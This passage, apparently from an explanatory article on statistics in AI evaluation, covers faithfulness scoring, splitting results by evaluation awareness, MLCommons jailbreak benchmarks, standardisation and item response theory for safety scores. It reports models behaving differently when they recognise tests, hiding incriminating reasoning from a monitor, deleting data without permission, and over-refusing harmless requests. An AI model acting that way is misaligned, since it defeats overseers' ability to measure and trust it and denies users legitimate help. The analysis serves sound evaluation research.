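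GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, solved 515 of 1,000 original problems. It was faithful on 507 of all 1,000 problems (50.7%) and on 299 of the 515 it solved (58.1%). Counting only correct answers therefore raised its faithfulness score by 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4).

The size of this gap follows from a short formula. Let *A* be 1 if the model is faithful on a problem and 0 if not, and let *C* be 1 if it solved the original and 0 if not. The restricted score is *E*[*AC*] / *E*[*C*], where *E* means the average over all problems. Subtracting the full score, *E*[*A*], gives

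gap = (*E*[*AC*] − *E*[*A*] × *E*[*C*]) / *E*[*C*] = Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two things vary together, and *P*(*C* = 1) is the share of problems solved. For GLM-5.3, the gap is (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515, or 7.4 points. The gap is zero if faithfulness and correctness are unrelated, or if the model solves everything.

Part of the gap is related to difficulty. Problems with fewer steps were easier, so they made up a larger share of the correct answers, and GLM-5.3 also tended to be more faithful on the shortest ones. Differences in the number of steps accounted for 42.8% of the gap (interval about 27% to 69%). This is an association, and its size depends on the measure. The share was 26.6% when Pan and Pan instead grouped the problems by how much the change moved the correct answer. They don't attribute the rest to a collider, because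 that would require the model to reach correct answers by shortcuts that bypass its reasoning, and they detected none in the main runs.

The evidence from models other than GLM-5.3 is weaker. DeepSeek's v4-flash had a gap of 6.0 points, but the gaps for two other models were only 2.4 and 1.6 points and could be due to chance. The faithfulness measure also partly tests arithmetic. Each changed problem was a new task, so a model that is bad at arithmetic would tend to fail both versions, which links faithfulness to correctness however the model reasons. Still, the restriction clearly changed the score, and it was unnecessary because every problem already had a score. Pan and Pan recommend using all the outputs whenever testers can score them, and otherwise stating which ones they left out.

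### Models that recognise a test

A harder case is a model that recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. Developers search the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, and it seems natural to set aside the transcripts that contain them and trust the rest.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 replayed internal coding tasks, using an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a 53% difference, for actions such as deleting data without permission. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of transcripts, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this affected the comparison, OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model showed such signs, and Astra then had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

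OpenAI removed each dropped task for both models, so they were still compared on the same tasks. The result makes it unlikely that stated awareness explains most of Astra's advantage. But there are so few flags that the 95% interval for the 53% reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, treating the flags as independent. The change from 53% to 57% therefore means little. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor read to judge misbehaviour. Both misbehaviour and signs of awareness could therefore have become harder to detect.

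A more general problem with splitting transcripts by stated awareness is that awareness arises during the test. It depends on the model, so it can be a mediator between the model and its behaviour. It also depends on the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the task's plausibility drove awareness, and an implausible task may also change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

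A model's behaviour can even lead it to comment on testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more comments about testing than for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals, and to changes in how the model phrased them, than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

Suppose two models each misbehave on 100 of 1,000 tasks and refuse the other 900, and suspecting a test doesn't change how either behaves. Model P mentions testing in half of its refusals and model Q in a tenth. Neither model misbehaves in the transcripts that mention testing. In the rest, P misbehaves in 100 of 550 (18%) and Q in 100 of 910 (11%). Someone who relied on these separate results would wrongly conclude that awareness of testing makes both models safe and that P is more dangerous than Q.

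How often a model mentions being tested is also a poor measure of how often it notices a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned testing in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Setting aside transcripts in which a model mentions testing would therefore remove fewer from Opus 4.6, even though it was better at identifying tests.

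In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing, but a 7-point difference in style between test and ordinary tasks remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65.3 points. Because the researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, the sizes of these differences don't carry over to commercial products, but the experiments show that removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour.

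Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet solve the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals in six open-weight models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations. But these signals barely correlated with whether a response mentioned testing (below 0.19 in every model). Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, then tried three families of methods for detecting this from its internal activity, none of which was reliable.

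It is fairer for testers to control the cues themselves. They can write a realistic version and an obviously artificial version of the same task, assign them at random, and compare all the transcripts from each. Because the cues are set before the model responds, they don't depend on its behaviour. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found, in about 32,000 runs of six models, that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusal more reliably than remarks in the reasoning did.

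Researchers have also added or removed thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning, with conflicting results. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which these edits changed how often models acted covertly, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which they had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Such experiments measure the effect of written thoughts, so a small effect doesn't rule out a larger one when a model recognizes a test without writing that it has.

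If a model recognises often enough that it is being tested, its results may not be useful however they are divided. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail. The model often said it recognised the tests, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised many others without saying so.

### Chance findings in small strata

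Even when splitting results is causally sound, it leaves fewer cases in each stratum and creates more comparisons that could show a difference by chance. If a tester compares two equally safe models in 20 independent strata, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. A model's developer and its critics could each pick out a stratum that supports their case.

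Pan and Pan's results show how noisy small groups can be. In a pilot with 100 problems, the gap for GLM-5.3 was 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 19.1. They estimated needing about 400 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. In the full run, the gap was −1.1 points for the 104 two-step problems and +8.5 points for the 123 eight-step problems. With so few problems in each group, the negative gap does not establish that the restriction has the opposite effect on two-step problems.

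One remedy is to choose the strata before seeing the results. A tester might commit to comparing models by hazard and by language, and label any other breakdown exploratory. Similarly, Pan and Pan chose one pooled test across four models as their main analysis and treated each model's result as descriptive. This limits the number of chances for a false finding and lets readers count them, though false findings can still occur.

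An interaction test checks whether an effect differs between subgroups. Suppose an update cuts failures in English from 50 to 30 out of 500, and in Spanish from 20 to 16 out of 200. The English improvement of 4 percentage points is statistically significant and the Spanish improvement of 2 points isn't. That doesn't justify a headline saying the update works only in English, because the difference between the two improvements is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −4.5 to 8.5. The data are compatible with the update working equally well in both languages, or even better in Spanish.

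Partial pooling is a compromise between separate figures and a single average. It moves each stratum's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. As *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) explains, the amount depends on how much the true effects vary compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. In a simple version,

estimate = *k* × stratum rate + (1 − *k*) × overall rate, where *k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

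Here *τ* is the typical variation between strata and *σ* is the uncertainty in the stratum's own rate. Suppose the overall failure rate is 10% and strata typically differ from it by 3 points. A stratum with 10 failures in 50 responses has an observed rate of 20%, but *k* is about a third, so the estimate is 13%. With 200 failures in 1,000 responses, the observed rate is still 20%, but *k* is about 0.91 and the estimate is 19%.

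Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the tester has no particular reason to expect one stratum to be worse than another. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to a similar assumption in 1972 because schools were already known to differ widely. A tester who expects disguised requests to cause more failures can account for this, for example by moving the failure rates for those requests towards the average for disguised requests only. Partial pooling can also make a small stratum that really is dangerous look closer to average, so for severe hazards the tester should publish the raw counts as well.

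## Comparing scores after the test itself has changed

When developers revise a benchmark, they often change much more than the mix of easy and hard prompts. The difference between last year's score and this year's then reflects all of those changes, even if both versions are sound.

MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers that develops benchmarks, has published two versions of a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around an AI system's safeguards. In October 2025, *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish et al., 2025) reported that attacks lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points. A year later, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) reported a drop of 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the difference as direct evidence of better safety,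 because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. A journalist who saw only the two figures could easily conclude that AI systems had become much harder to attack.

### What changed between the two versions

Both versions have the same basic design. Testers send each prompt to a system as written, then send it again in several forms altered by attacks, and judge all the responses by the same standard. The loss of safety is the failure rate under attack minus the failure rate without attack. Within one version, the prompts and hazards are the same in both conditions, so a difference in their mix can't explain the loss. Between versions, very little stayed the same:

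| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
| Hazards | 12 | 11 |
| Judge | one model | several models working in stages |
| Failures without attack | 20.1% | 11.08% |
| Failures under attack | 39.9% | 18.65% |
| Average loss of safety | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

All the text systems in both versions are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them.

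The testers also chose the prompts differently. For version 1.0 they ran about 12,000 candidates through 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They ranked these by how many systems had responded safely, kept the top 75 for each hazard, and had two reviewers pick 24 of them. Every prompt therefore had a failure rate of at least 2 in 12, or 17%, among the screening systems, and the ranking favoured prompts close to that minimum. The 11.08% is the failure rate on prompts that most systems handle safely and a few do not, so it doesn't estimate how often systems fail on harmful requests in general.

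### Small and large systems

The average loss of 7.57 points combines two very different groups. The three smaller systems lost about 21 points each on average, or about 63 in total. If each system counts equally, all eight lost a total of about 60.6 points (8 × 7.57), so the five large systems together gained about 2.4 points, an average of 0.5 each. Because 21 is rounded, the true average gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 points. The attacks therefore did not make the large systems less safe on average.

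The published average therefore depends on how many small systems took part. MLCommons selected ten systems, aiming for five of each size, but two could not complete the test after a hosting company changed its catalogue. If both were small and had also lost 21 points, including them would have raised the published average from 7.57 to 10.3.

The comparison between small and large systems also depends on MLCommons's cutoff of 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's Gemma 4 31B, right at the cutoff, counted as large and scored slightly better under attack than without it. Counting it as small would have cut the small systems' average loss from about 21 points to less than 16.

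The small systems' 21 points are close to the 19.8 points in version 0.5, but three systems are too few to establish that only the choice of systems has changed. The 39 earlier systems are anonymous, so readers can't pick out the small ones for comparison. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in generating the prompts for one attack and choosing the settings for the attacks, so its loss may be overstated.

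### Systems that scored better under attack

Three of the five large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, failed less often under attack than without it. None of the 39 text systems in version 0.5 did so. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations, and their results don't show which is right:

- The system didn't understand the altered prompt, so it gave a harmless answer.
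- The system gave a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge didn't understand.
- The system recognised the form of the attack and refused.

A system that is safe because it can't follow the prompt may become less safe as it becomes more capable. A system that refuses anything resembling an attack may also refuse harmless requests written in the same way, and may still answer a harmful request in a form it hasn't seen. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that attackers almost always got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards, so its result in the MLCommons test is weak evidence that it resists attacks in general.

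### Rises and falls by hazard

The losses also varied by hazard. These are the results from version 1.0, pooled across all eight systems:

| Hazard | Change in points | Failures without attack | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | +15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | +14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | +11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | +9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
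| Child sexual exploitation | +9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | +8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | +8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | +4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | +2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | +1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Violent crimes had the lowest failure rate without attack and the largest rise under attack. Sexual content had the highest rate without attack and was the only hazard whose rate fell. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks can undo the most refusals on the hazards that systems normally refuse most reliably. Failure rates have less room to rise where systems already fail often.

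The failure rates under attack are all within eight points of one another, so the size of each rise depends mostly on the rate without attack. Violent crimes had the largest rise of the 11 hazards but the third-lowest failure rate under attack. Its safeguards could therefore seem the weakest or among the strongest, depending on which of the two figures a reader saw.

The low rate for violent crimes also comes from very few failures. With 24 prompts and eight systems, there were 192 responses per hazard, so 3 failures is 1.56%. Even if the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 4.5%, and they aren't independent, because they come from only 24 prompts. Two more failures would have reduced the rise to 14.07 points, less than the rise for indiscriminate weapons. For sexual content, the fall of 2.64 points is about five responses out of 192 and could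 easily be due to chance.

In version 0.5, violent crimes had a failure rate of 24.8% without attack, the third-highest of the 12 hazards. Hate had the lowest, at 11.1%, but rose the most under attack, by 25.7 points. The two versions' results probably differ because they used different prompts under the same headings, different systems and a different judge, not because systems became 16 times safer on violent crimes in a year while getting worse on hate. In both versions, though, the hazard with the lowest failure rate without attack rose the most under attack, and sexual content, which had the highest, rose the least or fell. This is what one would expect if Maple and colleagues are right about refusals.

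### Standardising two scores

When only the mix of cases has changed, standardisation can make two scores comparable, as it did for the admission rates at Berkeley. The tester works out each system's failure rate in every stratum, chooses one mix for both scores, multiplies each rate by that stratum's share of the mix, and adds up the results.

In the invented example of plain and disguised requests, the pooled failure rate rose by 5.6 points although the new model was safer on both kinds (1% against 2%, and 15% against 20%). Standardising the scores removes the false rise:

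| Mix applied to both models | Old model | New model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test: 90% plain, 10% disguised | 3.8% | 2.4% | −1.4 |
| New test: 40% plain, 60% disguised | 12.8% | 9.4% | −3.4 |
| Half plain, half disguised | 11.0% | 8.0% | −3.0 |

The new model scores higher than the old one under every mix of requests, but the difference is larger when the mix has more disguised requests, because the model improved more on those than on plain ones.

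When neither model is better in every stratum, the choice of mix can decide which one scores higher, as with models P and Q earlier. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes an experiment that drew tests of 1,000 questions from one large collection in four different ways and repeated the process 100 times. Changing the mix of questions shifted the models' scores and reversed the order of some pairs. A publisher should therefore choose the standard mix before seeing the results, and explain the choice. To estimate users' risk, the publisher can use the mix of requests in real use, if that mix has been measured. To follow a trend, keeping the same mix from year to year may be enough.

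The published MLCommons figures can be adjusted for the change in hazards between versions. Version 0.5 covered 12 hazards, and version 1.0 dropped one of them, specialised advice. Weighting the other 11 equally gives an average loss of 19.8 points in version 0.5, the same as with specialised advice included. The change in hazards therefore explains almost none of the fall to 7.57 points in version 1.0. This calculation can't correct for differences in the prompts within each hazard.

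### Splitting a change into a mix effect and a rate effect

Standardisation can also split a change in a pooled rate into two parts. The rate effect comes from changes in failure rates within the strata, and the mix effect comes from changes in each stratum's share of cases. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 to explain differences in death rates between populations.

The two splits of the 5.6-point rise given earlier differ only in whether the model or the test changes first. If the model changes first, the failure rate falls from 3.8% to 2.4% (a rate effect of −1.4 points) and then rises to 9.4% on the new test (a mix effect of +7.0). If the test changes first, the failure rate rises from 3.8% to 12.8% (a mix effect of +9.0) and then falls to 9.4% with the new model (a rate effect of −3.4).

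Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain how Kitagawa avoided choosing between the two orders by using averages. In the notation of the earlier section, where *w* is a share of cases and *r* is a failure rate,

rate effect = Σ<sub>s</sub> ½(*w*<sub>old,s</sub> + *w*<sub>new,s</sub>) × (*r*<sub>new,s</sub> − *r*<sub>old,s</sub>)

mix effect = Σ<sub>s</sub> ½(*r*<sub>old,s</sub> + *r*<sub>new,s</sub>) × (*w*<sub>new,s</sub> − *w*<sub>old,s</sub>)

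For the two models, this gives −2.4 points for rates and +8.0 for mix. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version, which uses the old values throughout and puts the remainder in a separate interaction term. Here the parts are −1.4 for rates, +9.0 for mix and −2.0 for the interaction, which arises because the new test has more of the requests on which the model improved most. The averaged version is convenient, but it describes a test that nobody ran, with 35% disguised requests. If the two orders give very different answers, publishing both is more informative.

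Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the rates and shares, not the individual records. A benchmark's publisher can therefore keep its prompts secret and still let others check whether a change in mix explains a change in score. MLCommons doesn't yet publish enough for this, because it gives results by hazard only for all systems combined. Maple and colleagues say they withheld each system's results by hazard because they couldn't give adequate margins of error.

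*Monitoring trends and differences in COVID-19 case-fatality rates using decomposition methods* (Dudel, Riffe and colleagues, 2020) used Kitagawa's method to study the share of people with confirmed infections who died. In Germany this share rose from 1.8% to 4.6% between March and June 2020, and almost 99% of the rise came from a shift towards older patients. In Italy it rose from 4.3% to 14.0%, almost entirely because death rates within age groups went up. A simulation in *Estimation of standardized real-time fatality rate for ongoing epidemics* showed that a change in patients' ages can also make overall fatality appear to fall when the rate in each age group is steady or rising.

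Percentages like the German one become confusing when the two effects have opposite signs. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a hospital in Kazakhstan, found that deaths fell by 7.56 per 1,000 births, made up of a rate effect of −8.01 and a mix effect of +0.45. The researchers had earlier attributed about 95% of the improvement to the rate effect. They withdrew that figure, which ignored the signs, and reported the two effects directly. In the example of the two models, the mix effect was 125% of the rise and the rate effect −25%, but few readers would find those percentages helpful.

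### A gap that almost disappeared

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *OCTAVE* from a benchmark of capability, not safety. They asked 11 combinations of a model and agent software to build complete browser games, then checked the code against 1,800 requirements. They scored the requirements for design complexity and divided them into four equal groups by difficulty. The combinations met 39.5% of the easiest group and 29.3% of the hardest, a gap of 10.28 points.

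The gap looks very different when the requirements are divided by the source of the game:

| Source of the game | Share of requirements | Easiest group met | Hardest group met | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players' requests, desktop | 42% | 18.34% | 20.48% | +2.14 |
| Players' requests, mobile | 42% | 37.80% | 36.69% | −1.11 |
| Mechanics of commercial games | 11% | 56.91% | 49.73% | −7.18 |
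| Experts' designs | 6% | 72.11% | 72.73% | +0.62 |

Weighting the four changes by each source's share of all the requirements leaves a gap of only 0.33 points. Most of the original gap arose because the easiest group contained more requirements from sources on which the systems did well. For two of the four sources, the systems met a larger share of the hardest requirements than of the easiest. Once the source is known, this measure of complexity does little to predict which requirements a system will meet, though difficulty itself may still matter.

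Standardisation can also widen a gap. The systems met 38.6% of the requirements stated in the instructions for mobile games and 28.4% for desktop games, a difference of 10.2 points. But the desktop set included ten games designed by experts, on which the systems did especially well, and the mobile set had none. When Li and colleagues left those ten out, both sets had the same mix of sources and the difference grew to 14.7 points.

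### What standardisation cannot repair

Even this larger difference doesn't prove that mobile games are easier to build, because the two sets contained different games and requirements, and the judge sometimes received the requirements in a different way. Standardisation corrects for differences in the shares of the strata but assumes that the rest of the test is comparable.

A new judge can change the failure rate in every stratum even if the mix stays the same. Comparing each system with and without attack doesn't solve this problem, because the judge's errors don't fully cancel. Suppose that attacks raise a system's true failure rate from 10% to 30%. With a perfect judge, the measured loss would be 20 points. With a judge that catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, the measured rate would rise from 26% to 38%, a loss of only 12 points. When checked against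 human labels, the newer MLCommons judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and the older one 29.7%, so part of the change between versions could come from the judging. If the testers have saved the old responses, they can run the new judge on them and compare both versions using the same judge.

The COVID-19 figures have a similar problem. A country that tests few people may miss many mild cases, which can raise both the average age of its confirmed patients and their death rate within each age group. Dudel and colleagues caution that the split doesn't show why either part changed. Similarly, a rate effect in an AI test may come from harder prompts within a stratum rather than worse behaviour by the model.

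Standardisation also cannot supply a result for a stratum that nobody tested. If the old model had never received a disguised request, no choice of weights could show how it would have responded. The tester could compare the models on plain requests only, or test the old model on disguised requests. When a stratum is small, reweighting can magnify the noise in its failure rate. The old model's 20% failure rate comes from only 100 disguised requests. Giving disguised requests 60% of the weight produces the new model's 3.4-point advantage, but the 95% interval runs from an advantage of 8.4 points to a disadvantage of 1.6.

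The most direct solution is to run both versions of a test on some of the same systems. Because open-weight models can be stored and run again unchanged, MLCommons could run version 1.0 on a sample of the 39 systems tested with version 0.5. Any consistent change in their scores would have to come from the test, which would make the rest of the fall from 19.8 to 7.57 points easier to interpret.

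## Combining different hazards into one safety score

Combining results on different hazards into one score takes more justification than combining results on a single hazard. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, tests models on five benchmarks and reports a single mean. A buyer who treats the model with the highest mean as the safest assumes that the benchmarks measure a common quality, that their weights reflect how much each hazard matters, and that a good result on one hazard can make up for a bad result on another.

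### Item response theory

Exam designers also have to ask whether their questions measure the same quality. A maths exam full of long word problems may partly measure reading. Many designers check this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that use a record of who passed which questions to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's properties.

A common version gives each item two properties. Difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing, and discrimination is how sharply the chance rises around that point. If a model has ability *θ*, and an item has difficulty *b* and discrimination *a*, then

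chance of passing = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of −1 passes it 12% of the time and a model with an ability of 1 passes it 88% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the pass rates are 38% and 62%, so the item is much weaker evidence of which model is stronger.

Passing a safety test usually means refusing a harmful request. In such tests, "ability" is just a tendency to refuse, so a model that refused every request would be rated highly able.

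Researchers can also estimate several abilities for each model, with different test items depending on different abilities. A single score loses little information if one ability predicts the results about as well as several, but it mixes different abilities together if several predict the results much better.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure one thing

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. Then they used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores, called factors, that could explain why results on some benchmarks rise and fall together. For the 134 models with complete results, one factor explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three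 factors group the benchmarks like this:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

The researchers named the factors after seeing the groups, and they say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three from their data. The case against a single factor is much stronger, since one factor left more than half of the differences unexplained. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). Benchmarks also didn't always group according to their stated purpose. Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusal of harmful requests, but it was in the same group as TruthfulQA.

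OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that look harmful. Models score well by answering these requests. OR-Bench-Hard scores correlated negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

A model can raise its simple average across the eight benchmarks by refusing indiscriminately, because five of them are meant to test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal. Suppose an update raises a model's score by 4 points on each of the five, lowers it by 16 points on OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The average goes up by half a point, although the product has become much less useful.

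Averaging opposing tests also makes different models look alike. If two tests have the same spread of scores and a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + *r*)/2 times the variance of either test. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so their average keeps about 95% of the variance. Averaging either one with OR-Bench-Hard keeps only 12% to 17%, so a very strict model and a very permissive one could get nearly the same score.

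A second study reached a similar conclusion with different benchmarks. In Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), the nonprofit research institute analysed the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them from its own safety suite. The method had no information about what each benchmark was for. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The correlations for some of the safety benchmarks were surprising. (The table leaves out plus and minus signs, because the direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary.)

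| Safety benchmark | Strength of correlation with safety | Strength of correlation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| ToxiGen | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| WMDP | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| BBQ | 0.06 | 0.85 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its questions also require the model to keep track of who did what, so a model can score badly simply because it is confused. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer, and models score higher if they lack that knowledge or won't share it. Better reasoning therefore goes with a higher BBQ score and a lower WMDP score. If a developer improved only a model's reasoning, a composite containing both tests would probably show a gain in fairness and a loss in security, which could offset each other.

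Even a single benchmark can combine different kinds of request. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four HELM Safety datasets that seem to test refusal. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separated the 81 models. Its 398 usable items are 199 direct requests for harmful help, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

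Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them from the rest. The prediction error, measured by log-loss, fell from 0.322 with the best single-ability version to 0.258 when they gave each model three abilities, one for each kind of request. Copyright was the most distinct of the three, probably because reproducing song lyrics depends on what a model memorised as well as on its tendency to refuse. Even without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests reduced the error slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278.

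Copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench. A model that passes 90% of the other items and 20% of the copyright items scores 72.5%, as does one that passes 70% of the other items and 80% of the copyright items. But the second model complies with three times as many requests for things like phishing emails and chemical weapons.

Combining different hazards into one safety score can distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, they found 13 items on which one company's models still did better. When they matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. They caution that the narrower matching could also hide real differences between the companies, and that they had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

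### Doubts about the method

Item response theory was designed for exams with thousands of students and perhaps a hundred questions. AI benchmarks have thousands of questions but few models to test. Many of those models are also similar to each other, because companies release several versions of each.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four common estimation tools on simulated results, for which they knew the true abilities. The simulations covered 18,000 conditions based on six popular benchmarks. The classical tools sometimes failed on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

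This objection applies to Stewart and colleagues, who used one of the faster methods on 81 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more models but met the same difficulty. They split their models in half and looked at the 25 AdvBench items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of that discrimination, or 68% after the researchers added a statistical correction that shrinks extreme estimates.

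This objection weakens the estimates for particular items more than the finding that safety isn't one quality. Stewart and colleagues also checked the correlations between items without fitting an item response model, and the results again suggested more than one factor. Anyone with the pass rates could check whether strict models do worse on OR-Bench-Hard. However, the three studies are not fully independent, because they all include HarmBench and many of the same model families. The number of dimensions found also depends on which benchmarks the researchers include. Ai2 found a reasoning dimension partly because six of its 16 benchmarks were reasoning tests.

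Publishing an ability estimate in place of a percentage also has drawbacks. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail different items. The method gives more weight to items with high discrimination, meaning those that are good at telling models apart, but failures on these items are not necessarily the most harmful. Estimates also may not carry over between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated versions of the same benchmarks and found that difficulty stayed fairly consistent, while discrimination was the least consistent property.

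### Weights are exchange rates

If two benchmarks measure different things, someone has to decide how much each should count. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 80% and answers 90%. If *w* is the weight on refusing harmful requests, and 1 − *w* is the weight on answering harmless ones, then

A's score = 95*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 35*w*

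B's score = 80*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 10*w*

The scores are equal when 45*w* = 30, so *w* is two thirds. B is ahead below that weight and A is ahead above it:

| Weight on refusal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| Two thirds | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Four fifths | 88.0 | 82.0 |

Model A blocks 15 more of every 100 harmful requests than model B, but it also turns away 30 more of every 100 harmless ones. If blocking harmful requests gets two thirds of the weight and answering harmless ones gets one third, a percentage point of the first counts as much as two of the second, and the models tie. Equal weights count a point of each the same, which is also a value judgment, though it may look neutral.

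The rate changes again when we count actual requests. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, A gives 5 harmful answers and B gives 20, but A also refuses 3,960 harmless requests and B only 990. Choosing A means refusing 198 extra harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. That could be a good trade-off if the harmful answers explain how to make a nerve agent and a very bad one if they are rude jokes, so no fixed pair of weights suits both cases.

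When one model is better on both measures, it ranks higher whatever the weights. A publisher can therefore identify the pairs of models whose order depends on the weights, and so on a judgment about values.

A benchmark's stated weight can differ from its influence on the ranking. In an equal mean of five benchmarks, each has a weight of 20%, but if nearly every model scores about 93% on three of them, the other two mostly determine the ranking. Including the three saturated benchmarks also shrinks the differences between models' overall scores. Two models that are 20 points apart on HarmBench and equal on the other four benchmarks would be only 4 points apart in the mean.

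Economists and statisticians have dealt with the same questions in indices that rank countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, warns that weights in an additive index determine how much of one indicator makes up for a shortfall in another, even when the people who set them think of them as measures of importance. It recommends recalculating the ranking with other reasonable weights and methods to see how far each country moves. A benchmark's publisher could do the same with almost no effort, because it doesn't require running any model again.

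### Ranking models by vote

Evaluators can avoid choosing an exchange rate by using only the order of the models on each hazard. Combining these rankings is then like counting votes, with each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate. This is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies eight voting procedures to benchmarks with many tasks.

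Voting brings its own difficulties. Suppose three models have these rankings on three hazards:

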